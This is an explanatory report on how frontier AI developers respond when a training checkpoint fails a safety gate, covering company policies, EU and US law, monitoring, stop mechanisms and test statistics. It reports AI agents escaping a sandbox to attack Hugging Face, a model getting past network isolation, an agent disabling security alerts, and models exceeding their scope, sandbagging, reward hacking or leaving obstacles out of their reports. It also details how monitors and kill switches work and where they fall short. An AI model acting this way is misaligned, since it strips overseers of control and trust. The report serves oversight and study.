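# What a frontier AI developer can do when a training checkpoint fails a safety gate

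## Training runs, checkpoints and safety gates

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They train a model in runs, which are continuous jobs that occupy a large cluster of chips for days to months. During a run, they save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, and test some of them for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. They also set safety gates, which are points where a model must meet stated safety conditions before the developer continues training it, uses it inside the company or releases it to the public. When a checkpoint fails a gate, the developer has to decide what to do with the model, the run and the computation it has already paid for.

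### How a frontier model is made

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. *GoCkpt* (2025), a paper on saving checkpoints faster, divides each training step into three parts. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of data with its current weights. In the backward pass, the software computes gradients, which measure how much a small change in each weight would change the model's error. In the update, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) shifts the weights slightly to reduce that error. The update at step $N$ turns the weights $M_N$ into $M_{N+1}$ and the optimizer's own records $O_N$ into $O_{N+1}$. A run repeats this step many thousands of times.

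Pretraining is the first stage and usually the longest. The model learns to predict text and other data, and gains most of its general knowledge in the process. Commercial developers publish little about their recipes, so the clearest public account of the stages comes from Olmo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases the data, code and intermediate checkpoints along with the finished weights. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the model is pretrained on text from crawled sources, then goes through "midtraining" on a high-quality mix meant to jump-start reasoning, and finally learns to handle long inputs from a large collection of scientific documents.

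A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions until it is fine-tuned. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) documents three stages of fine-tuning for the previous generation, OLMo 2. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization then moves the model towards the preferred answer in each pair. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training software adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well.

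Reinforcement learning (RL) after pretraining now does much more than make small improvements to a model. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on a model it released in September 2026, the company's reasoning models learn through RL to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer (a "chain of thought"), to try different strategies, and to recognise their own mistakes.

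RL training also raises two safety problems that matter less in pretraining. The first is reward hacking, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes as a model earning a high score by an unintended and often risky route. The second is that the model runs code and uses tools in many RL tasks, so a poorly contained run can affect outside systems long before anyone has decided to release the model.

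### What a checkpoint holds

Using a model requires little more than its weights, but resuming its training also requires the optimizer's saved state, as *DataStates-LLM* (2026) explains. This state makes up most of a checkpoint's size. Modern training mostly uses optimizers such as Adam, which keeps two extra values for every weight: a running average of recent gradients (momentum) and a measure of how much those gradients vary. If the software stores the weight and both extra values at the same precision, optimizer state takes up two thirds of the checkpoint. Checkpoint size also grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the network and with the square of their width, so doubling the width about quadruples the size.

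Even weights and optimizer state together do not fix what happens next. A resumed run should also see the right data, in the right order, with the right step size. *SOLAR* (2026), a paper on automatic control of the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), lists what its system restores when it goes back to an earlier copy:

- the model's weights and the optimizer state;
- the position in the learning-rate schedule;
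- the settings for mixed-precision arithmetic, which stores some numbers less exactly to save time;
- the state of the random-number generator on each processor;
- the position in the training data.

To test this, the researchers multiplied the learning rate by eight, which disrupted the run, and then restored the saved state. The run returned to its original course to within 3 × 10⁻⁷ and drew identical data samples. Keeping the checkpoints added 0.59% to training time for a model with one billion weights, the largest in the experiments but small by frontier standards. The result therefore shows that near-exact restoration is possible, but not how well it works on a frontier cluster.

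A developer's options also depend on how many checkpoints it keeps and for how long. *SOLAR* needs only two, saved 1,000 updates apart, because it is meant to undo sudden numerical problems. A safety failure may have started much earlier. If a model began to mislead its users 50,000 steps ago, both of the latest checkpoints already have the fault. The original *OLMo* (2024) release included more than 500 checkpoints at intervals of 1,000 steps, plus tools that show which data the model was trained on at each step. A developer with a similar archive can look for when a behaviour appeared and check what the model was being trained on at the time. The developer also needs to protect the archive, since anyone who steals a checkpoint has the model. OpenAI encrypts its Astra checkpoints and restricts access to them, according to the system card.

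### Where the gates sit

Companies set most of these gates themselves, in published safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, compares twelve of these policies. Nine state when or how often the company will evaluate its models, typically during training and before and after deployment. Some policies also require the company to halt if its protections fall short.

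Safety gates can apply earlier to more dangerous models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, sets two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could significantly worsen an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability would open a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, so OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

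OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments that limit what it can reach. During internal deployment, OpenAI's staff use the model while the company tests the model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) and monitors it closely. During external deployment, customers use the model, and OpenAI has to protect against both misuse and misalignment at scale.

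A model can gain access to more systems each time it advances. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report by IT之家 on the November post, says that frontier training environments will have no live internet connection, whereas staff using a model internally can give it access to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI therefore relies more on alignment and live monitoring during internal use. A sealed sandbox is an easier test of a model's behaviour than internal use with this wider access.

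The clearest example of a gate between two stages is the one OpenAI built for Astra. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI tightened its controls and soon afterwards concluded that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It then introduced a new gate. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) calls it a "mandatory alignment-evaluation gate before broader internal deployment". The system card describes these evaluations as "blocking", meaning that a failure stops the model from going further. It also describes an initial period of restricted use before staff in general could use Astra models as coding agents. OpenAI also paused workloads that did not comply with the new safeguards until it could make them comply.

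Gates between stages leave a gap, because a model can train for months within the research stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, though OpenAI treats this as an aspiration and concedes that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to reach. The Indian Express reports that the guidelines would also have developers track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set thresholds that block further progress. The guidelines would close only part of the gap, because they cover RL training but not pretraining.

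Some checks run continuously. During RL, OpenAI counts signs of misaligned behaviour across training steps. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists these counts among the evidence for deciding whether to continue, modify or pause a run.

All of these gates are OpenAI's own. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. *GPT-6 Astra Crosses a New Capability Threshold* (2026), a commentary on the release, objects that OpenAI wrote and assessed the "Critical" threshold itself, and that nobody outside the company can say whether it matches another developer's highest level. The objection is fair, and it applies to passes as much as to failures.

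### Three kinds of failure

A checkpoint can fail a gate because of what the model can do, what it tends to do, or inadequate protections around it.

A capability failure means that the model can do something dangerous and adequate safeguards are not in place. Cyber ability like Astra's can lead to such a failure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them against a wide range of well-defended systems without human direction. Whether a model with this ability passes the gate depends on its safeguards. OpenAI released Astra with stronger safeguards two days after announcing it, and the same model would have failed without them.

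A behaviour failure is a problem with what the model tends to do, such as deceiving users or exceeding its permissions. OpenAI reports a small example from its own offices, in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. A much weaker model could make the same mistake, because it takes no rare skill.

A safeguard failure means the security or monitoring around the model is inadequate. On September 20, 2026, the network isolation around a model in training at OpenAI failed, and the model gained limited access to the internet. IT之家 reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

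The September case also shows that one event can belong to two kinds. The isolation had a weakness, and the model exploited it. If OpenAI had repaired only the isolation, the model would still have tended to test the limits, and if it had only retrained the model, the next one could have exploited the same weakness.

Each kind of failure needs a different repair, so a developer needs to know which one it has. Safeguard failures need work outside the model rather than changes to its weights. After the Hugging Face attack, many of OpenAI's workloads stayed paused until engineers had moved them to upgraded environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The move caused significant costs and delays for frontier research.

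Further training may remove a behaviour failure. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test that gives a model an impossible or corrupted task and records whether it exceeds its authorised scope instead of stopping to ask for help. *GPT-6 Astra Crosses a New Capability Threshold* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, exceeded its scope in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and that Astra did so in none. This is encouraging, but it is limited evidence that training can repair a failed checkpoint, because Astra is a different model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), much changed between the two, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading in RL. The comparison therefore doesn't show which change helped, or whether more training would have fixed a failed checkpoint of Sol. OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures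 does not establish reliability across settings. Behaviour can also get worse again in later models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports on their work.

Capability failures are harder to train away, partly because developers usually want the capability. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, and a model that cannot find flaws is of little use for that. Developers are left with building safeguards strong enough for the model or using a less capable one. A less capable model may stay below one threshold but still need the full set of safeguards for another. Of OpenAI's late 2026 releases, GPT-6.2 Astra reached the company's High level for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI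 research itself, and the less capable GPT-6.2 Sol did not, but both reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, as thezvi also reports.

### The four options

When a checkpoint fails, the developer has four options for the run itself:

1. It can pause, halting the run with the intention of resuming once certain conditions are met.
2. It can roll back, discarding recent training and continuing from an earlier checkpoint.
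3. It can change the data or the training objective, so that further training pushes the model in a different direction.
4. It can carry on training while release stays blocked.

A developer can combine several responses to a failed gate. It might pause the run, return to a checkpoint from before the bad behaviour appeared, fix the grader that rewarded that behaviour, and resume training while still blocking release. The suitable responses depend on the kind of failure, since neither a rollback nor better data will fix a leaking sandbox. A pause doesn't change the weights, so it helps only if the developer uses the time to fix something.

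## What company frameworks and laws require after a failed gate

Most frontier developers have published a policy that commits them to some response when a model crosses a danger threshold, and the European Union, California and New York have added their own rules. These policies and rules limit how a developer can respond to a failed gate, but few require it to stop training. The few that do are company policies, which companies can rewrite, and the EU's Code of Practice, which they can choose not to sign. The California and New York laws require developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, but neither law itself requires them to halt a training run.

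### OpenAI's halt clause

Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework (April 2025), OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. When a model reaches the Critical level in any of them, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

The halt lasts until protections are "specified", so OpenAI can end it by setting out which protections a Critical model needs. A separate rule requires OpenAI to have safeguards in place throughout development that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under these two rules, training can resume once OpenAI has written a standard and built protections that meet it. The framework does not set out what the standard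 must contain, and its appendix gives example safeguards and security controls for High models only.

The High level does not require OpenAI to halt development, but OpenAI must apply security controls while it develops a High model and add safeguards against misuse before outside customers get access. For High cybersecurity capability, it must also add safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. For High self-improvement capability, OpenAI lists only the security controls.

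All of these rules respond to capability failures, so a model that deceives its users but stays below High in all three areas triggers none of them. OpenAI separately tracks two kinds of bad behaviour as research topics. One is sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a safety test than it would in real conditions. If a model does this, OpenAI must use a better test or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. The other is undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or systems that monitor the model. If a model at High or Critical level shows this tendency, OpenAI must show that its safeguards work despite it.

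OpenAI also has discretion over which checkpoints it tests. The framework mainly covers deployments, including major agents that only OpenAI's staff use. For a model still in training, OpenAI selects "an appropriate checkpoint" to test when its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. A run could therefore cross a threshold some time before anyone tests for it.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including any decision to accept remaining risk. The company's leadership appoints members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, and the group cannot hold up a decision by withholding its recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision where necessary.

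One exception allows OpenAI to lower its safeguard requirements in an area if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the situation and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger. The exception does not mention the halt clause but is still relevant to that clause, because a lower safeguard standard for Critical systems would be easier to specify and meet.

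*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance. This is a fair criticism of phrases such as "sufficiently minimize", which let OpenAI decide what is sufficient. The halt clause is firmer because it names an action OpenAI must take.

### Whether the clause allowed Astra's training to continue

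The halt clause had its first real test with Astra. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused the internal Astra activities that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the others continue. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirmed that some Astra training and evaluations met the new requirements, while a significant number of workloads remained paused. OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level on September 1.

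On a permissive reading, OpenAI kept to its framework. The halt clause applies to a model that has reached the Critical level, and in August OpenAI had made only a preliminary assessment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company had not yet classified Astra as Critical. The framework also covers models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach that level, but it requires extra safeguards during their development, which only makes sense if development continues. Even if Astra had already crossed the threshold, OpenAI could argue that its new rules on isolation, network access and monitoring were the standard the clause called for. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* also describes the framework as requiring OpenAI to slow Astra's development, not stop it, until it had the right safeguards.

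In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, OpenAI reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. On this stricter reading, Astra was a Critical model from August 7, and OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until a Critical standard existed. It is not clear that one did. On August 18, OpenAI wrote that it had defined and started implementing stronger requirements over the weeks since the Hugging Face attack, but did not say when they were complete. It also called for a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

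The wording favours the permissive reading. OpenAI could train Astra in secured environments if it had specified a Critical standard before continuing that training, or if Astra had not yet reached the Critical level. Nobody outside the company can check whether OpenAI specified the standard in time, because the framework does not require it to publish the standard or record when it adopted it. OpenAI also decides for itself whether Astra has reached the Critical level. A developer can therefore avoid the halt clause for a time by describing a model as possibly Critical, although OpenAI did impose burdensome restrictions on Astra during those weeks.

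OpenAI missed one expectation it had set for itself in version 2 of its framework, which was to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported on the rewrite while Astra was in development, and two weeks later OpenAI designated Astra under the old text. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, according to The Indian Express. In its November post on safety reviews between stages, OpenAI wrote that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, but the post does not replace the framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by November.

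### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic used to have the most detailed commitment to pause. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities grew faster than its capacity to make them safe. Later versions set out a procedure for this. Under version 2.2, from 2025, a model that crossed a capability threshold needed a matching level of security. Anthropic also had to compare any model in pretraining with the model that had crossed the threshold. If the model in pretraining was at least as capable, Anthropic had to pause its training until the required security was in place.

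Under the same version, Anthropic would delete a dangerous model's weights if it could not secure the model even with temporary measures. If the problem was misuse by customers, it would withdraw the model and offer a less capable one. Anthropic expected to need either step only rarely, because it could usually put temporary protections in place first. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made these decisions. Like OpenAI's framework, this version had an exception for competition, which allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections.

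Deletion goes further than any of the four options for a run. A pause or a rollback leaves the dangerous checkpoint in storage, where someone could still steal it. Deleting the weights removes that risk, but also destroys the work that went into them and the evidence of what went wrong.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the general pledge to pause. Axios quotes Anthropic as saying that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others kept training and deploying models without strong protections. Semafor reported that month that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on publishing Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of the company's models.

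If the most careful developer stops and a careless one takes its place at the frontier, the public may end up facing the more dangerous model, which is a real reason for Anthropic to consider its competitors before pausing. But Anthropic has to judge for itself what those competitors would do, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. If several similarly advanced developers all reason this way, none of them has to pause, however dangerous their models become. OpenAI's exception is narrower on paper, since it requires a public announcement and proof that a competitor has acted without comparable safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can still choose to pause, but it no longer has a rule that requires it to do so regardless of its competitors.

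### Google DeepMind, Meta and the other developers

Google DeepMind bases its Frontier Safety Framework on "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, version 3.0 groups these levels under misuse, AI research and development, and misalignment. This scope is wider than OpenAI's three areas, although the framework still starts from what a model can do.

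When a Google model comes close to one of these levels, the company draws up a response plan, which may include pausing further development until adequate protections are ready. Google decides whether to pause, but an internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before the company makes the model generally available. Version 3.0 extends this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Google also treats some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they do little for society unless other developers adopt them too.

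Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, as METR quotes it, the company "will stop development" if a model reaches the critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. At the high threshold, one level below, Meta holds back the release but can continue working on the model. Senior leaders make the decisions. The commitment to stop is limited because it applies only when mitigation has failed and because a model reaches the threshold only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario in cybersecurity or in chemistry and biology. If an attacker could achieve the same result with other available tools, the model has not reached the threshold.

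Commitments to stop development are common but not universal. Of the twelve policies METR compared in December 2025, eight included conditions for halting development and nine for halting deployment. Only six had both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. Amazon, xAI and Naver had conditions only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA only for development, and Cohere had neither. METR counted version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so the total for development halts now overstates what the companies promise.

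### From the Seoul commitments to the EU Code

Many of these policies go back to an agreement between governments and companies at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to publish how they would assess and manage severe risks, and four more joined later. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company chose for itself, so the promise clearly covered training as well as release. However, it was voluntary, and nobody had the power to enforce it. Anthropic's current position is hard to reconcile with that promise, since a company that continues development because a competitor is close behind may be developing a model whose risks it cannot keep below its thresholds.

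The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains the closest thing to a public duty to stop. The EU published it in 2025 to help developers show that they comply with the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. Under Measure 4.2, signatories commit to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company has to reduce them before proceeding. It may have to restrict or withdraw the model, add protections, and then assess the risks again.

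The developer decides what level of risk is acceptable, within limits. Measure 4.1, which METR reproduces, requires measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. A company may also consider the model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do. The Code can therefore cover a behaviour failure that OpenAI's capability thresholds would miss. It also seems to allow retraining, because changing how a model behaves is one way to reduce its risk. A signatory with a deceptive checkpoint would have a stronger case for training away the deception than for adding capability to the same checkpoint.

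OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign still has to meet the AI Act's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, but can do so another way. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

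It is less clear how far these powers apply during training. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but it also calls for developers to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life. If the Commission tried to stop a training run for an unreleased model, the developer could rely on the exemption. The Code's commitment on development therefore goes further than the Act's clearest powers.

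OpenAI's summary of how it follows the Code is more explicit about release than about training. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, a model with unacceptable remaining risk "is not deployed" until further protections reduce that risk enough. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve the model for continued development and internal use. This implies a model with unacceptable risk would not get that approval, but OpenAI does not state that it would stop the training run.

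### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they assess dangerous capabilities and decide whether their protections are good enough for release or extensive internal use. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

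After a failed gate, the most important legal duty is the company's duty to comply with its own published framework. If the framework includes a promise to stop training, breaking that promise could also break the law, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The promise has legal force only while it remains in the framework, which the company can change if it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

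Under this California law, OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework, but its clearest halt clause, which applies at the Critical level, is in the Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI (2026) introduced the governance document in May, it described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. The governance document applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally, so it might not cover a checkpoint that OpenAI has not yet deployed.

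A prosecutor could still argue that the two documents should be read together, because the governance document presents them as jointly describing OpenAI's practices. The California law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. But OpenAI might not break the law if it trained a Critical model without specifying a standard, even though it would break its own policy.

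New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and follows California's approach. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban. Even the earlier version would have let a developer continue training, as long as it did not deploy the model.

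The table compares what each text requires of a developer whose model has crossed a threshold.

| Rule | Training | Internal use and release | Who decides | Main exception or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Halt at Critical until a standard is specified | Safeguards before release from High upwards, and before large-scale internal use for cyber | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse | Weaker safeguards if a competitor acts without comparable ones |
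| Anthropic policy, version 2.2 (replaced) | Pause until security is sufficient | Withdraw the model, or delete its weights | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Competitor passes a threshold without equivalent protections |
| Anthropic policy, version 3.0 | No general pledge to pause | Published risk reports | Anthropic | No pause without a significant lead |
| Google DeepMind framework, version 3.0 | May put development on hold | Safety case before release and some internal use | Internal governance bodies | Some protections are only recommendations for the industry |
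| Meta Frontier AI Framework | Stop at critical if mitigation fails | No release at high | Senior leaders | Counts only what the model uniquely enables |
| EU Code of Practice | Do not proceed until risks are acceptable | Same | Developer, with Commission enforcement of the AI Act | Voluntary; developer sets the criteria |
| California SB 53 | No halt duty beyond the developer's own framework | Publish, comply and report | Developer; attorney general enforces | Developer can change its framework |
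| New York RAISE Act | No halt duty beyond the developer's own framework | Publish, comply and report | Developer; state enforces | Not in force until 2027 |

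## Confirming the failure and finding its cause

Company frameworks set out what must happen once a model has crossed a threshold, but a failed test is only evidence that it has. The result may be a false alarm, and halting a large cluster over a false alarm is expensive. Or the problem may be real and growing with every training step. Before choosing among the four options, a developer should therefore take five steps, in this order:

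1. Preserve the checkpoint and the logs.
2. Decide whether to halt the run at once.
3. Repeat the test.
4. Work out which kind of failure it is.
5. Find when the behaviour began and what caused it.

### Preserving the evidence

Training software often deletes old checkpoints to save space, so the team should first copy the failed one somewhere the software won't delete it. The copy should include the optimizer state and the position in the training data, in case the team needs to resume training from it. The team should protect earlier checkpoints in the same way, because it will later use them to find when the problem began.

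The logs should include the test prompts, the model's full answers and tool use, the version of the grader, and the order of the training data. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, in its September guidelines, recommends keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, where nobody can edit them afterwards. This prevents accidental changes and makes it harder for an agent to hide what it did.

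### Deciding whether to halt at once

Whether to pause training during the investigation depends mainly on whether the model can do damage in the meantime. If a saved copy did badly on a test in a sealed environment, the run can usually continue for a few hours while the team repeats the test. At worst, the developer wastes a few hours of computation. If an agent in training may have reached a system outside its sandbox, continuing is much riskier, because restoring an earlier checkpoint doesn't undo anything the agent did elsewhere.

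*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a training run at OpenAI that went wrong when nobody was in a position to stop it. The researchers were training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages of fiction in a positive tone. A second model supplied the reward by predicting which continuations human raters would prefer, and a penalty kept the text close to ordinary language. A code rewrite introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, so the model got the highest reward for the text raters liked least. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, and the text stayed fluent. Because the raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, whatever the opening passage. The researchers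 were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

The paper suggests a mechanism like Toyota's "Andon cord", which factory workers can pull to stop the production line. It would have let any of the raters end the run. The bug did little harm in 2019 because the model could only write text. A reversed reward would be much more dangerous in a run where the model executes code and uses tools.

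Under OpenAI's August 2026 rule, its safety, security and research teams can stop a run. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends those teams a highest-priority alert. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. For models at least as capable as Sol, the monitoring covers all RL training and evaluations that involve tools. Since August 7, it has also covered all other use of Astra with tools.

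The rule requires anyone who wants to keep going to justify it, so an alert that nobody can explain should lead to a pause. This is sensible when a short pause does far less harm than an intrusion. However, the first 30 minutes start when the monitoring system flags the concern, which may be some time after the model began to misbehave. Even if everyone meets the targets, an hour can pass between detection and a pause.

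A month later, OpenAI took much longer to stop a run. When a model in training got past its network isolation on September 20, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. But the run continued until someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, as NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports. OpenAI said the run had not stopped automatically as expected, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff were apparently unsure whether they or the software should decide to stop it.

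In November, OpenAI introduced a central system called Control Room to make stopping a run more reliable. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job receives an ID when it starts. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After a stop order, Control Room refuses the job's requests, and the job stops getting output within 35 seconds. The stop does not depend on the job's own code, which varies between projects and changes often. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests.

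Control Room speeds up only the last step, since a person or a monitoring system still has to order the stop. It cuts off the model's output, but CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the underlying process may keep running. Cutting off the output should be enough in RL, because without new attempts the model soon has nothing new to learn from. Pretraining uses existing text, so Control Room presumably would not stop a pretraining run. OpenAI has also set some critical alerts to pause the affected work automatically, as its guidelines on safety cases recommend.

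### Repeating the test

Suppose a developer allows bad behaviour in at most 1% of trials, and a checkpoint misbehaves in 5 out of 200. The measured rate is 2.5%, but the sample is small. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 0.8% to 5.7%, so the checkpoint may still meet the limit. A model with a true rate of exactly 1% would misbehave five or more times in about one in twenty tests of this size.

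A larger test can show whether the failure is real, because quadrupling the number of trials cuts the width of the interval roughly in half. If the developer runs 800 new trials and finds 20 cases, the measured rate is still 2.5%, but the interval narrows to about 1.5% to 3.8%. The whole interval is now above the limit, so the developer can treat the failure as real.

These intervals assume that the trials are independent, which is often untrue. A developer might get 200 trials by running 10 tasks 20 times each, and a model that misbehaves once on a task is likely to do so again on the same task. If each task has $m$ trials and the correlation between their results is $\rho$, then $n$ trials carry about as much information as

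$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the 200 trials are worth only about 42. Adding more tasks therefore helps more than repeating the same ones.

The developer should also decide the size of the repeat test before seeing any results. A checkpoint that misbehaves in 2.5% of trials on average has about a 12% chance of misbehaving no more than twice in 200 trials, which would put its measured rate within the limit. If the team reran the test up to five times and stopped at the first pass, it would clear this checkpoint almost half the time.

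False alarms also add up across different tests. If a safe model takes 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64,$$

or 64%. The developer could make each test stricter about what counts as a failure, but it would then miss more real ones. A better approach is to repeat only the failed tests on new trials. A safe model would have to fail the same test twice, which brings the overall chance of a false alarm down to about 5%. This too has a cost, because a test that catches a real problem 90% of the time will catch it twice in a row only 81% of the time.

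Monitoring produces many more false alarms, because real misconduct is rare. Suppose a monitor checks a million episodes, of which 100 involve misconduct. If it catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will raise about 10,100 flags, of which only 99 are real. Nobody could investigate all the flags by hand within 30 minutes.

According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI reduces the number of alerts by checking them in stages. Detectors that use little compute first look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, even if that means more false alarms. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can check the purpose of the evaluation. This matters because a model in a cybersecurity test may have instructions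 to attack a target. For sensitive work, a further stage compares the transcript with network logs and other records before alerting a person. Frontier RL runs skip the detectors and go straight to the AI reviewer.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how well this works. CIOL points out that OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room to stop jobs, or how many of those stops came from false alerts.

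### When a dangerous checkpoint passes

A developer has much more reason to repeat a test that the model failed than one it passed, so missed failures are harder to discover than false alarms.

A model that never misbehaves in $n$ independent trials could still have a true misbehaviour rate as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without misbehaviour. For example, Astra never exceeded its authorised scope in OpenAI's test. If that test had 100 trials, Astra's true rate could still be about 3%. With 1,000 trials, the upper limit would be about 0.3%.

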